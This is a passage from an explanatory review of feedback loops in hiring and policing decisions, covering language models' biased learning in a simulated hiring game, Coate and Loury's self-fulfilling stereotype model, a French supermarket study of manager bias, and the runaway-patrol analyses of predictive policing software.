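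The size of the error is harder to judge. The scale stopped at 0, so any uncertainty could only push the average up, and Carro and colleagues note that models may avoid extreme numbers. Still, it is very hard to explain a mean of 76 as caution about the end of the scale. They tested no treatments that worked, so we don't know whether a real effect would have raised the ratings. They had no human comparison group and didn't ask the models to reason in writing.

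Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found another way that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral misread evidence. The models chose between slot machines in fixed pairs or threes and also saw the results for the machines they hadn't chosen, so their feedback wasn't selective. The error is to judge a machine by how it compared with the others in its set. For example, a player who remembers only which machine in each pair paid more will prefer a $20 machine that was paired with a $14 one over a $30 machine that was paired with a $36 one.

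The models often showed this tendency. When the prompt spelled out how each result compared with its neighbor's, they chose correctly more often on the original sets (82% instead of 75%) but less often on new combinations (73% instead of 77%). An employer could therefore show a model how every applicant would have done and still get poor comparisons between groups that had competed for different jobs.

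A list of hires records somebody's choices, which a model may mistake for evidence of quality. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The larger sum is enough to explain that preference, but the models still came to prefer Tenits. A model that reads a list of thirty Reku janitors could likewise assume that someone had a good reason to choose them.

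### Whether newer models do better

The evidence on newer models is mixed. GPT-5 committed early to one agent, much as GPT-4 did, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored about as well as the UCB algorithm in most of the tests with labels. When interpreting evidence, GPT-5.2 was close to neutral about the two companies but still strongly preferred the larger animal community.

How long a model reasons may matter more than when it came out. In Guiomar and colleagues' task, GPT-5 with little reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 presses, the button it named had a 52% chance of being the right one, given the results it had collected. With long reasoning, that chance was 80%. None of these experiments includes the newer models released since.

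### Which failure better data would repair

The bandit studies support Wu and colleagues' view that the models explored too little. Different research groups found that models from several companies committed early to an option, even when options often failed and when the models had a tally of their results.

Written reasoning made no clear difference to the models' accuracy in the identification test, which suggests that the main problem was too little information in the records, not misreading. In Guiomar and colleagues' task, reasoning improved how models read evidence much more than how they gathered it, so it should have raised accuracy here if misreading had been the main problem. This is weak evidence, because the models in the hiring game wrote ordinary chain-of-thought answers, which helped much less than long reasoning in Guiomar and colleagues' task, and because even perfect reading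 couldn't have raised the score very far.

If a model believes something false about the Tufas because it gathered evidence poorly, it should give up that belief when given a large record that covers the groups evenly. If it misreads evidence, as GPT-4o-mini did when it misjudged the useless medicine, the larger record won't help and may make it more confident in its mistake. If it fails to act on what it has worked out, it may describe the groups correctly but still hire as before.

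Misreading is much easier to fix than missing evidence. An employer can get around misreading with a simple program that calculates each group's success rate, without hiring anyone new. But to get the missing evidence about Tufa doctors, somebody has to hire Tufas as doctors.

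## When a belief about workers changes how they perform: economic models and French supermarkets

Hiring more Tufas as doctors would correct a false belief about them, because their success rate in the game never changes. But how much real workers study and how hard they work can depend on how employers treat them. A belief about a group can therefore produce the performance that seems to justify it, and an employer who collects more evidence will only become more confident in it.

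Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, worked out how a belief about workers could change how they perform when employers decide whom to promote. They built on a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which minority workers receive lower wages for the same work. Such unequal pay is illegal and fairly easy to detect, so Coate and Loury assumed equal pay within each job and let the groups differ in their chances of getting the better job.

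### How two equal groups end up with different skills

Events in the model happen in this order:

1. Workers decide whether to acquire a skill, for example by working hard at school. The cost varies from person to person, but it varies in the same way in both groups.
2. Each worker meets an employer, who sees the worker's group and a noisy signal of skill, such as a test score.
3. The employer gives the worker either a demanding job, which every worker wants, or a simple one that anyone can do. The employer gains if a skilled worker gets the demanding job and loses if an unskilled one does.

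Employers can't see the skill itself, so they combine the signal with their belief $\pi$ about the share of the group that has it. The lower $\pi$ is, the higher the score they require. Their optimal standard is $s^*(\pi)$.

Workers consider how much the skill would improve their chances. To a worker who expects to face the standard $s$, it is worth

$$\beta(s)=\omega\,[F_u(s)-F_q(s)],$$

where $\omega$ is the value of the demanding job, and $F_u(s)$ and $F_q(s)$ are the chances that an unskilled and a skilled worker score below the standard. Workers acquire the skill if it costs them no more than this. If $G(c)$ is the share of workers whose cost is at most $c$, the employers' belief about a group is correct when

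$$\pi=G\big(\beta(s^*(\pi))\big).$$

Employers' beliefs about a group determine the standard they set for its workers. That standard determines how much workers gain from acquiring the skill, and therefore how many acquire it. In equilibrium, that number matches what employers believed. If there are several equilibria, employers can believe that fewer workers in one group have the skill and be right, even though the groups started out equal.

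Several solutions are possible because the skill does little to help a worker get the demanding job when the standard is so low that almost everyone gets it or so high that almost no one does. Coate and Loury prove that there are at least two solutions above zero if, at some standard, more workers would acquire the skill than employers would need to expect to choose that standard. This condition holds whenever the demanding job is valuable enough to workers, or skilled workers are valuable enough to employers. Some solutions would not last, because a small error in the employers' belief would grow instead of fading.

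Coate and Loury call such beliefs both "self-fulfilling" and "self-confirming." "Self-fulfilling" fits better here because these employers are right about how many workers have the skill.

### An example with three test results

Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test that has three possible results. Skilled workers pass 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30% of the time. Unskilled workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20% of the time. Employers promote everyone who passes and no one who fails, so they only have to decide whether to promote workers with unclear results.

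To put their example in dollars, suppose the cost of acquiring the skill varies evenly across workers from $0 to $10,000, and the demanding job is worth $7,000 to a worker. An employer gains $2,000 by promoting a skilled worker and loses $3,000 by promoting an unskilled one. Promoting someone with an unclear result therefore pays only if that person is at least 60% likely to be skilled.

| | Employers promote unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
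|---|---|---|
| Chance of promotion with the skill | 100% | 70% |
| Chance of promotion without it | 20% | 0% |
| What the skill is worth to a worker | $5,600 | $4,900 |
| Share of the group that acquires it | 56% | 49% |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result is skilled | 66% | 59% |
| Share of the group promoted | 65% | 34% |

Both columns are equilibria. When employers promote workers with unclear results, 66% of those workers are skilled, which is enough to justify promoting them. When employers reject such workers, only 59% are skilled, which is too few to justify promotion. If employers promote unclear cases from one group and reject them from the other, a difference of 7 percentage points in skill becomes a difference of 31 points in promotions.

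A single fair-minded employer can't correct this alone. If one employer began to promote people from the disfavored group whose results were unclear, it would lose about $48 on each of them. Workers don't know in advance which employer they will meet, so one employer's change wouldn't persuade more of them to acquire the skill. If all employers changed together and workers expected it, the share with the skill would rise to 56%, and employers would gain about $281 on average from each of these promotions.

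Which group looks better in the example also depends on the record used. Everyone promoted from the disfavored group is skilled, compared with 86% of those promoted from the favored group, so the disfavored group looks better in the demanding job. But the test results support the employers' belief, since 34% of the disfavored group pass, compared with 39% of the favored group.

A rule that makes employers promote both groups at the same rate may remove the difference, but it can also backfire. Suppose the disfavored group makes up 5% of the workforce. The most profitable way for employers to comply is to keep the standard for everyone else and promote the small group's unclear cases along with some of those who fail. In the resulting equilibrium, which Coate and Loury call patronizing, employers promote about a fifth of the group's members who fail. The skill then makes less difference to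 a worker's chances, and the share who acquire it falls from 49% to 44%.

### When employers only fail to learn

Selective feedback can keep a group out of good jobs without changing its members' skills. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) treats a whole labor market as a bandit task. Firms hire one after another and share the results of past hires. They predict each candidate's skill from information such as exam scores and references, and they learn how to interpret this information separately for each group because they don't know that the same interpretation would be right for both.

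If the first few minority hires happen to disappoint, firms may underrate the group and never hire from it again, which Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation. When each vacancy attracts one candidate from each group, firms tend to correct this mistake. Eventually the majority candidate is so weak that even an underrated minority candidate looks better and gets the job, which improves the firm's estimate of the group.

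When each vacancy draws several majority candidates, at least one of them usually looks good, so firms may never hire the minority candidates who could correct their belief. Komiyama and Noda's theorem implies that, over 1,000 vacancies, ten majority candidates for every minority candidate are enough for a substantial probability that no firm hires from the minority again. The groups in Toma City were equally large, but applicants in the basic game differed only by group, so the model was never shown an outstanding Weki beside a weak Reku.

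In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi describe a firm that knows the groups are equally skilled and still stops hiring from one of them. The firm judges applicants more accurately if it has recently hired from their group. When it can't judge a group well, it gives little weight to good signs in an application, so fewer applicants from that group seem good enough to hire.

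In one example, a firm that could see skill perfectly would hire 16% of applicants. Under the model's formula, a firm that starts by hiring 5% of a group gets better at judging that group, and its hiring rate rises to almost 7% and stays there. If the firm starts at 4%, its judgment gets worse each round and the rate falls to zero. Unlike the bandit models, this model assumes that data become outdated, so a firm has to keep hiring from a group to stay good at judging it.

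In all these models the neglected group is as good as the other, but in Coate and Loury's model it actually has fewer skilled workers.

| Model | What the employer gets wrong | Do workers' skills change? |
|---|---|---|
| Lepage; Komiyama and Noda | How productive the group is | No |
| Baek and Makhdoumi | Which individuals are good | No |
| Coate and Loury | Nothing about current skill, but perhaps its cause | Yes |

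In the first row, too, competition among employers doesn't necessarily raise a group's wages to match its productivity, as Lepage (2020) shows in an earlier version of his model.

The mechanisms can also combine. Komiyama and Noda point out that if workers could choose whether to acquire skills, the firms' ignorance would discourage minority workers from acquiring them. An initially mistaken belief about good workers could then become true.

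### Trainee cashiers and the managers on duty

In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) looked for a faster effect, in which a manager's bias changes how people work on the same day. They studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain, using records of 4,371 scheduled working days. French law prohibits asking workers about their ethnicity, so specialists classified the cashiers by name. The researchers counted the 28% with a North African or sub-Saharan African first or last name as minority workers.

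The cashiers were on six-month training contracts and worked with different managers on different days. They had no say in their schedules, which a computer program set based on expected demand and the preferences of more senior staff. Glover and colleagues found that minority and majority cashiers had equally biased managers on average and worked similar hours on similar days, so the pairing of cashiers and managers was close to random within each store.

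To measure bias, the researchers gave managers an implicit association test, which records how quickly people sort words. The managers sorted French and North African names, along with adjectives for good and bad employees, such as "reliable" and "incompetent." Managers got a higher bias score if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with the bad adjectives than when French names did. By the usual cut-offs, 66% of the managers had a moderate to severe bias against minority workers, 20% had a slight one, 9% had little or none, and 4% preferred minority workers.

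Biased managers might simply be worse at managing everyone. Glover and colleagues therefore compared each cashier's work under more and less biased managers, and then compared the change among minority cashiers with the change among majority cashiers. The table shows that difference for a manager whose score was one standard deviation higher. (The average manager was 1.35 standard deviations from neutral.)

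| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | 1.0 percentage point more |
| Time at work, compared with schedule | About as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds more |

The effect on scanning is only about 1.5%, but the effect on absence is large compared with the average, and a cashier could lose the job after more than three absences. Working time fell mainly because minority cashiers were less likely to stay on after their shifts. The chain paid by the hour, and Glover and colleagues estimate that without manager bias, minority cashiers would have earned about 2.5% more.

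Minority cashiers who spent a day with a more biased manager also scanned slightly more slowly in the rest of the week. This suggests that bias reduced their work overall, rather than leading them to save their effort for days with better managers.

### Less attention rather than open hostility

Glover and colleagues later telephoned former cashiers, about half of whom responded, and asked them to rank their managers. Minority cashiers didn't report that biased managers disliked them, gave them worse breaks or put them on worse registers. They reported that biased managers were less likely to make them clean, which is usually the least pleasant task.

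The researchers think that biased managers avoided minority cashiers, perhaps because they felt awkward or worried about seeming prejudiced. A manager has to talk to a cashier to send her off to clean or ask her to stay late, so avoidance could explain why minority cashiers were given less cleaning and worked less time under biased managers. A hostile manager would presumably have assigned them more cleaning.

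The researchers treat a cashier's remembering a manager as a sign that the two had contact. Cashiers scanned about 1.5 more items per minute when they worked with a manager they later remembered. Minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager who was one standard deviation more biased.

Multiplying the drop of 1.5 percentage points by 1.5 items gives about 0.02 items per minute, so those two figures alone account for less than a tenth of the measured slowdown. Whether someone remembers a manager a year or more later is a crude measure of contact, so attention may matter more than this calculation suggests. When Glover and colleagues looked only at days with managers the cashier remembered, the effect of bias on scanning was a quarter smaller, though the estimate is imprecise.

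Biased managers may also have made minority cashiers anxious about confirming a stereotype. The cashiers didn't say that these managers made them feel less confident, but a survey can't rule out an effect they were unaware of. The evidence against open hostility is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative explanation.

### An accurate record and a wrong explanation

The researchers combined the measures into an estimate of how many customers each cashier served in a day.

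| Days | Majority cashiers | Minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 162 | 165 |
| Mostly with biased managers | 162 | 164 |
| Mostly with unbiased managers | 162 | 176 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and it rests on about 300 working days, because unbiased managers were rare.

Minority cashiers did better than their colleagues when managers weren't biased against them, but they lost this advantage under most managers. The first row is accurate, but someone who saw only that row would conclude that the two groups were equally good at the job and, wrongly, that the managers treated them alike.

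Glover and colleagues suggest that minority cashiers had an advantage because the chain set a higher bar for minority applicants. A firm that cares only about output will demand better qualifications from minority applicants if minority cashiers perform worse under its existing managers than their qualifications predict. Of the minority cashiers, 16% had studied beyond high school, compared with 5% of the others. The researchers didn't observe the hiring decisions, and they can't fully rule out the simpler explanation that recruiters disliked hiring minority workers and hired them only when they were clearly better.

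If their suggestion is right, the chain could defend its higher bar with accurate data, because minority workers would serve fewer customers once hired than equally qualified majority workers. But that gap would reflect how minority workers perform under these managers. A recruiter who concluded that minority workers were less capable would be mistaking the managers' effect for a trait of the workers.

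The remedies for the hiring game, a larger record and a program that calculates success rates, wouldn't help here. The program would calculate the cashiers' averages correctly but leave the chain's mistake about their cause uncorrected. Finding the cause requires comparing the same workers under different treatment, which Glover and colleagues could do because they knew which manager was on duty for each shift. They couldn't have found it from names and scanning speeds alone.

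Coate and Loury expect employers to make this kind of mistake. Someone with a fixed idea about a group and evidence to support it may not consider that employers' own behavior produced the evidence. But the inequality can last without this mistake, because an employer who understands the whole process still can't change it alone.

People can also misread a record in which the disadvantaged group does well. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, imagine two equally able students, Alice and Bob, whose school and future employers are convinced that Alice has less natural ability. When Alice does as well as Bob, the school and employers conclude that she is especially good at studying. The school then assesses her more closely, which gives her more reason to work hard, and her results improve further. The gap in results can close or even reverse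 while the school and employers still believe that Alice has less natural ability.

### What the bias test measured

The French study relies heavily on the implicit association test, which is not very reliable. When people take such tests twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.56. This random error tends to make effects look smaller, and Glover and colleagues calculate that the true effects could be about 1.8 times as large as measured.

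This addresses the objection that the test is noisy, but not that it may measure something other than belief. A manager may be quick to pair North African names with "incompetent" without thinking that minority cashiers are bad at their jobs. If such a manager avoids them out of awkwardness, changing the manager's opinion of their work might make no difference. Biggs raised the same issue about Merton's unions. The study is therefore better evidence that a manager's bias can lower performance than that a belief about performance can be self-fulfilling.

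Managers could also have become biased because minority cashiers had worked badly for them, since they took the test on average 17 months after the shifts in the data. The cashiers in the study are unlikely to have had much influence, because there were only about six per manager, and most managers had been at their store for over ten years, supervising 100 to 250 workers at a time. Glover and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out that earlier minority workers influenced the managers.

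All the results come from one chain, one country and one entry-level job. Even within the chain, the effects seemed concentrated in stores with few minority workers, so there is no reason to expect the same figures elsewhere. The researchers suggest that effects could be larger in jobs where workers depend on managers for training and advice, but they didn't measure this.

### How often the theory applies

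The supermarket study doesn't test Coate and Loury's model, which is about decisions that workers make years earlier. A cashier has the same skills on Tuesday as on Monday, so a change in performance from one day to the next must come from effort or opportunity. The model shows that a belief could produce a lasting difference in skill, but not how often this happens.

The model also assumes that all employers share the same belief. If some were more generous and workers could seek them out, the inequality might not last. Coate and Loury leave this possibility open.

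Workers also may not respond to incentives as precisely as the model requires. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, had people play the model as a game in a laboratory. The players easily reached the outcome in which equal promotion rates remove the stereotype. But they didn't settle into the patronizing outcome, which the model also predicts, because they acquired the skill more often than the theory says they should. They seem to have put extra value on being certain of promotion. Real workers may also keep investing in skills when the calculated benefit has fallen, which would make some of the model's bad outcomes less likely.

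In Kim and Loury's (2018) model, from *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, a group starts with a reputation, and shared optimism isn't always enough to overcome a poor one. Employers may go on judging young workers by the skills of an older generation that had less reason to acquire them. Kim and Loury argue that bad outcomes seem fragile only in models that leave out time, where members of a group who all came to expect fair treatment could acquire the skill and prove employers wrong.

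Workers' beliefs can also sustain a gap between two groups. In *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017), firms also decide whether to invest in a workplace where a group can do well, and workers have to guess whether a firm has done so. Workers who expect a bad workplace don't acquire the skill, and firms that expect unskilled workers don't improve the workplace. The resulting data would look much the same whether the workers' or the firms' pessimism came first.

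## Predictive policing and the kinds of feedback loop in automated decisions

Employers can misread a performance record because their own treatment of workers helped to produce it, and police departments can misread crime records for a similar reason. A crime gets into the records only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and officers come across crimes where they patrol. Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime is likely, and departments send patrols there. A district with many recorded crimes therefore gets more patrols, which may add more crimes to its record, even if it has no more crime than its neighbors.

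### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of such software, adapted its method from earthquake science. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and the software treats a recorded crime in the same way. Its predicted crime rate for a small area at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu$ is the area's background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of its past recorded crimes. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by $\theta\omega$ at first, and the increase then fades at a speed set by $\omega$. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites a simple explanation of why this works better for earthquakes. Seismographs are everywhere, so they pick up an earthquake wherever it happens, but police officers aren't everywhere.

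Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tried the method on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys provide a source of information besides police records. They used a national survey and a simulated population that matched Oakland's residents to estimate that drug use was fairly even across the city. But in the police records for 2010, two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

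Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

In this result, skewed records alone skewed the predictions, without a feedback loop. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas then climbed further and further above the rate elsewhere.

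The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation can't show how much extra crime patrols find in reality. Critics also objected that PredPol doesn't make predictions about drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that the argument applies to any software that uses uncorrected police records. Even a representative record would become unrepresentative once targeted patrols began adding to it.

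### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the process to a model they could analyze exactly. One officer covers two districts, north and south. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for the north and black for the south. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same color.

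Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the north and 11% of visits to the south. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each district's share of crime, so 52% of them should go south. The urn starts with one ball of each color, and in this run the first four crimes the officer finds are all in the south.

| Crimes found so far | Red balls (north) | Black balls (south) | Chance that the next patrol goes south | Chance that the next crime found is in the south |
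|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 77% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 81% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 83% | 85% |

After a little over five weeks, the south gets five patrols out of six, though its crime rate is only a tenth higher than the north's. The chance of a run like this is 23%. There is also an 18% chance that the first four crimes all turn up in the north, which would give the district with less crime five patrols out of six.

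Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference, but this can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, the number of black balls grows like the number of red balls raised to the power $0.11/0.10=1.1$, so the south needs about 35 billion discoveries to reach 90% of the patrols. When crime rates are this close, an early lead matters far more than the real difference, and the north is still ahead about one time in three after 1,000 discoveries.

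If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random level, and the starting balls determine how likely each level is. With one ball of each color, every split is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. With many starting balls, the split tends to stay close to where it began, including any imbalance. Two of the Oakland areas started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. If their crime rates had been equal, the first would have kept about 62% of the patrols indefinitely.

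Lum and Isaac estimated that these two areas actually had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should have received 57% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues simulated the areas with an added rule that each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, because PredPol relies mainly on recent records. This lets one area take over faster, since new discoveries no longer have to outweigh all the past ones. A rough calculation gives the first area about 94% of the patrols after 1,000 days, and in the simulations its share approached 100%.

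The urn counts the crimes found in each district without dividing by the number of visits, whereas Thompson sampling keeps track of failures as well as successes. Suppose the officer has made 1,000 visits to the north and found 100 crimes, and 9,000 visits to the south and found 990. The observed rates are 10% and 11%, and there is plenty of evidence that the true rates are close, but the urn would still send about 91% of patrols south.

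### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues' correction makes up for the uneven visits. Whenever the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball, and it records the crime only if that ball is the other color. If 90% of the balls are black, it keeps 10% of the crimes found in the south and 90% of those found in the north. On an average day, the urn then gains

$$0.90\times0.11\times0.10=0.0099$$

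black balls and

$$0.10\times0.10\times0.90=0.0090$$

red ones. The ratio is 11 to 10, the same as the ratio of the crime rates, so the urn drifts back towards the correct 52%.

A department could also keep every record and divide it by the chance that a patrol was there, a standard method in surveys. A crime found in a district with a 10% chance of a patrol would count as 10 crimes, and one found in a district with a 90% chance would count as about 1.1. Both versions change only the data that go into the software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter by simulating a year of PredPol 300 times. Without the filter, the patrol shares fluctuated wildly and didn't settle at the correct level. With it, they stayed around that level but were still noisy.

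The correction works only if the department knows each district's chance of a patrol and that chance is above zero. If no officer ever goes north, there are no northern discoveries to weight more heavily, so the correction can't make up for the missing records.

### When residents report crimes themselves

Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and officers on the scene make about 6%, according to figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Residents can report a crime regardless of where officers are patrolling that day, so their reports weaken the feedback loop.

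Ensign and colleagues calculated the remaining error. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, their formula gives the south 54% of the patrols in the example above, instead of 52%. The first of the two Oakland areas would get 60% instead of 57%. The department could remove this error by filtering only its own discoveries and giving full weight to reports from the district it didn't patrol.

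An error of two or three points is small compared with a takeover, so the loop should matter most for offenses that police mainly discover themselves. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes this point about offenses that British police find through stop and search.

A more serious difficulty is that people report crimes less often in some districts than in others. Ensign and colleagues assume that reports match the true crime rates, and they warn that their correction may fail otherwise. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá from a survey of its 19 urban districts. Across districts, the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33%. The simulation did not add crimes found by patrols to the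 records, so it had no feedback loop.

A model similar to PredPol's still sent police to the wrong places. In Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, it predicted only 20% of the correct number of crime hot spots. In Kennedy, where victims reported crimes about twice as often, it predicted 126%.

Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but the predicted hot spots were still often in the wrong places within a district. Most cities also don't have the detailed surveys this correction requires. Researchers can look for districts whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar districts, but *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show how much crime is missing from the records.

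### What the Los Angeles trial could detect

The results above come from models and simulations, but *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map with twenty target areas, each 500 feet square. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the other days, and the officers didn't know which had done so.

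The table adds up the arrests of Black, Latino and white people in the three divisions. (Brantingham and colleagues adjusted the counts for one division that had fewer algorithm days.)

| | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 41%, 45%, 14% | 41%, 46%, 13% |
| Arrests inside the target areas | 169 | 326 |
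| Black, Latino and white shares | 49%, 40%, 12% | 56%, 34%, 10% |

Across whole divisions, the ethnic shares of arrests were almost the same on analyst days and algorithm days, so the software doesn't seem to have changed the overall pattern of arrests. But only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the target areas, so even a large change there would barely affect the totals.

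Inside the target areas, arrests nearly doubled on algorithm days, and the Black share of arrests was 7 percentage points higher. There were so few arrests that this difference in share could be due to chance. The trial can't rule out a real effect either, because it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rise was about 13 points or more.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better predictions, since the algorithm's areas also had far more recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The explanation is reasonable for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. It is weaker for offenses that officers discover themselves, because each discovery can add to both recorded crimes and arrests.

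The trial wasn't designed to detect a runaway loop. The software used reported burglaries and car thefts, so arrests couldn't feed back into its predictions. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated at random within the same division, so any effect one method had on the crime records would have affected the other too. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol.

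Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, point out that the trial didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after long use. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that conventional maps of crime hot spots also produced feedback loops. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the extra patrols went to white neighborhoods. So replacing the software with older methods wouldn't necessarily remove the loop, and the disadvantaged group can differ from city to city.

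### Patrols that prevent crime

Patrols can also deter crime, which reduces the number of crimes recorded. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the department added two types of burglary to the crimes the software predicted, which changed the target areas on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old target areas in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places that did and didn't appear on the maps.

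Appearing on the map reduced serious property and violent crime in target areas by about 3 incidents per 1,000 areas per shift, or roughly 30%. Traffic incidents, which are mostly discovered when police are present, seemed to increase, though this evidence was weaker. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not measurably among Black people, which widened the racial gap.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes the software predicts. Patrols sent because of a burglary forecast can reduce the number of burglaries recorded, while those sent because of a traffic forecast can increase the number of traffic offenses recorded.

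### Five kinds of loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by which part of the process a decision changes. They reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and found that five kinds covered all the examples.

| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward for later decisions | A group that a college rarely admits stops applying |
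| Individual | What a person or place is really like | Inspections reduce the number of incidents at a site |
| Feature | What a decision-maker can observe about a person | A repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which results enter the data for later predictions | An employer learns only about the people it hired |
| Outcome | A result, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

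The hiring game has a model loop. The language models aren't retrained between hires, but the results in the conversation take the place of training data, and each choice determines which result is added next.

Predictive policing creates a model loop when the crimes officers discover are used to make later predictions, and an individual loop when patrols reduce crime. The uneven reporting in the Bogotá simulation is a fault in the data but not a loop, because patrols did not affect it.

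The French supermarkets fit the outcome loop best, because biased managers lowered minority cashiers' output on the days they worked together. Under Pagan and colleagues' definition, this becomes a loop only if someone uses the results again, for example if the chain judges new applicants by them. Coate and Loury's model has an individual loop, because workers who expect unfair treatment don't acquire the skill.

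### Why the kind of loop decides the remedy

A false belief in a model loop is self-confirming, so collecting the missing evidence can correct it. In individual and outcome loops, a belief can be self-fulfilling, in which case more data of the same kind will only support it.

Pagan and colleagues simulated both situations with a system that recommends a video and predicts each user's interest in it on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model loop, the system learned only from users who received the recommendation. It made poor predictions for the less interested group, which it rarely served, but occasional recommendations to that group eventually removed the error. In the outcome loop, receiving a recommendation made users more likely to click. The system started without error, but after about 10,000 steps it overestimated one group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the other's by the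 same amount.

Feedback can also reduce bias. In another version, a faulty measurement initially made the system underestimate one group's interest. Each recommendation then produced new, accurate information about the user, and the error disappeared. Breaking every feedback loop would therefore be a poor general rule.

Ensign and colleagues' correction suits a model loop in which the decision-maker still sees some results from every group. It would not help the French cashiers, whose work is already recorded. To help them, the supermarket chain would have to change how managers treat them.

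The correction can also mislead a police department if patrols prevent crime. Suppose heavy patrols keep burglary low in the south. The corrected records will accurately show little burglary there, so the department may move its patrols north, and burglary in the south would then rise again. To decide where patrols are needed, the department has to know how much crime there would be without them. It can't learn this by reweighting its records, but it can from a comparison like Jabri's, between similar places with and without extra patrols.

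Several loops can also operate at once, and then the order of the remedies matters. An employer that has long rejected a group may lack evidence about its members, and they may have stopped applying. Correcting the employer's estimates won't bring in applicants, so the employer would first have to persuade members of the group to apply again.

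## How such beliefs could enter real hiring: memory, shared records and recruiters who follow advice

A language model could start a feedback loop in a real company only if it influenced many hiring decisions, received what appeared to be their results, and used those results in later decisions. The models in Toma City did all of this because the experimenters designed the game that way. Real companies only partly meet these conditions.

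### Results that arrive late

The biggest difference between the game and real hiring is how soon the results arrive. In the game, a model learned how each hire had turned out before it filled the next vacancy. A real employer may need months to find out whether a new engineer is any good. If the engineer soon leaves or changes teams, the employer may never find out.

Delayed results don't prevent the loop. Suppose a company fills 40 posts a year, sees all the results at the end of the year, and chooses by Thompson sampling. It has no results in the first year, so it hires about ten people from each of four groups. Everyone has a 90% chance of success, and luck produces the records below.

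| Group | Successes in ten hires | Chance of getting the next job |
|---|---|---|
| Tufa | 10 | 62% |
| Aima | 9 | 17% |
| Reku | 9 | 17% |
| Weki | 8 | 4% |

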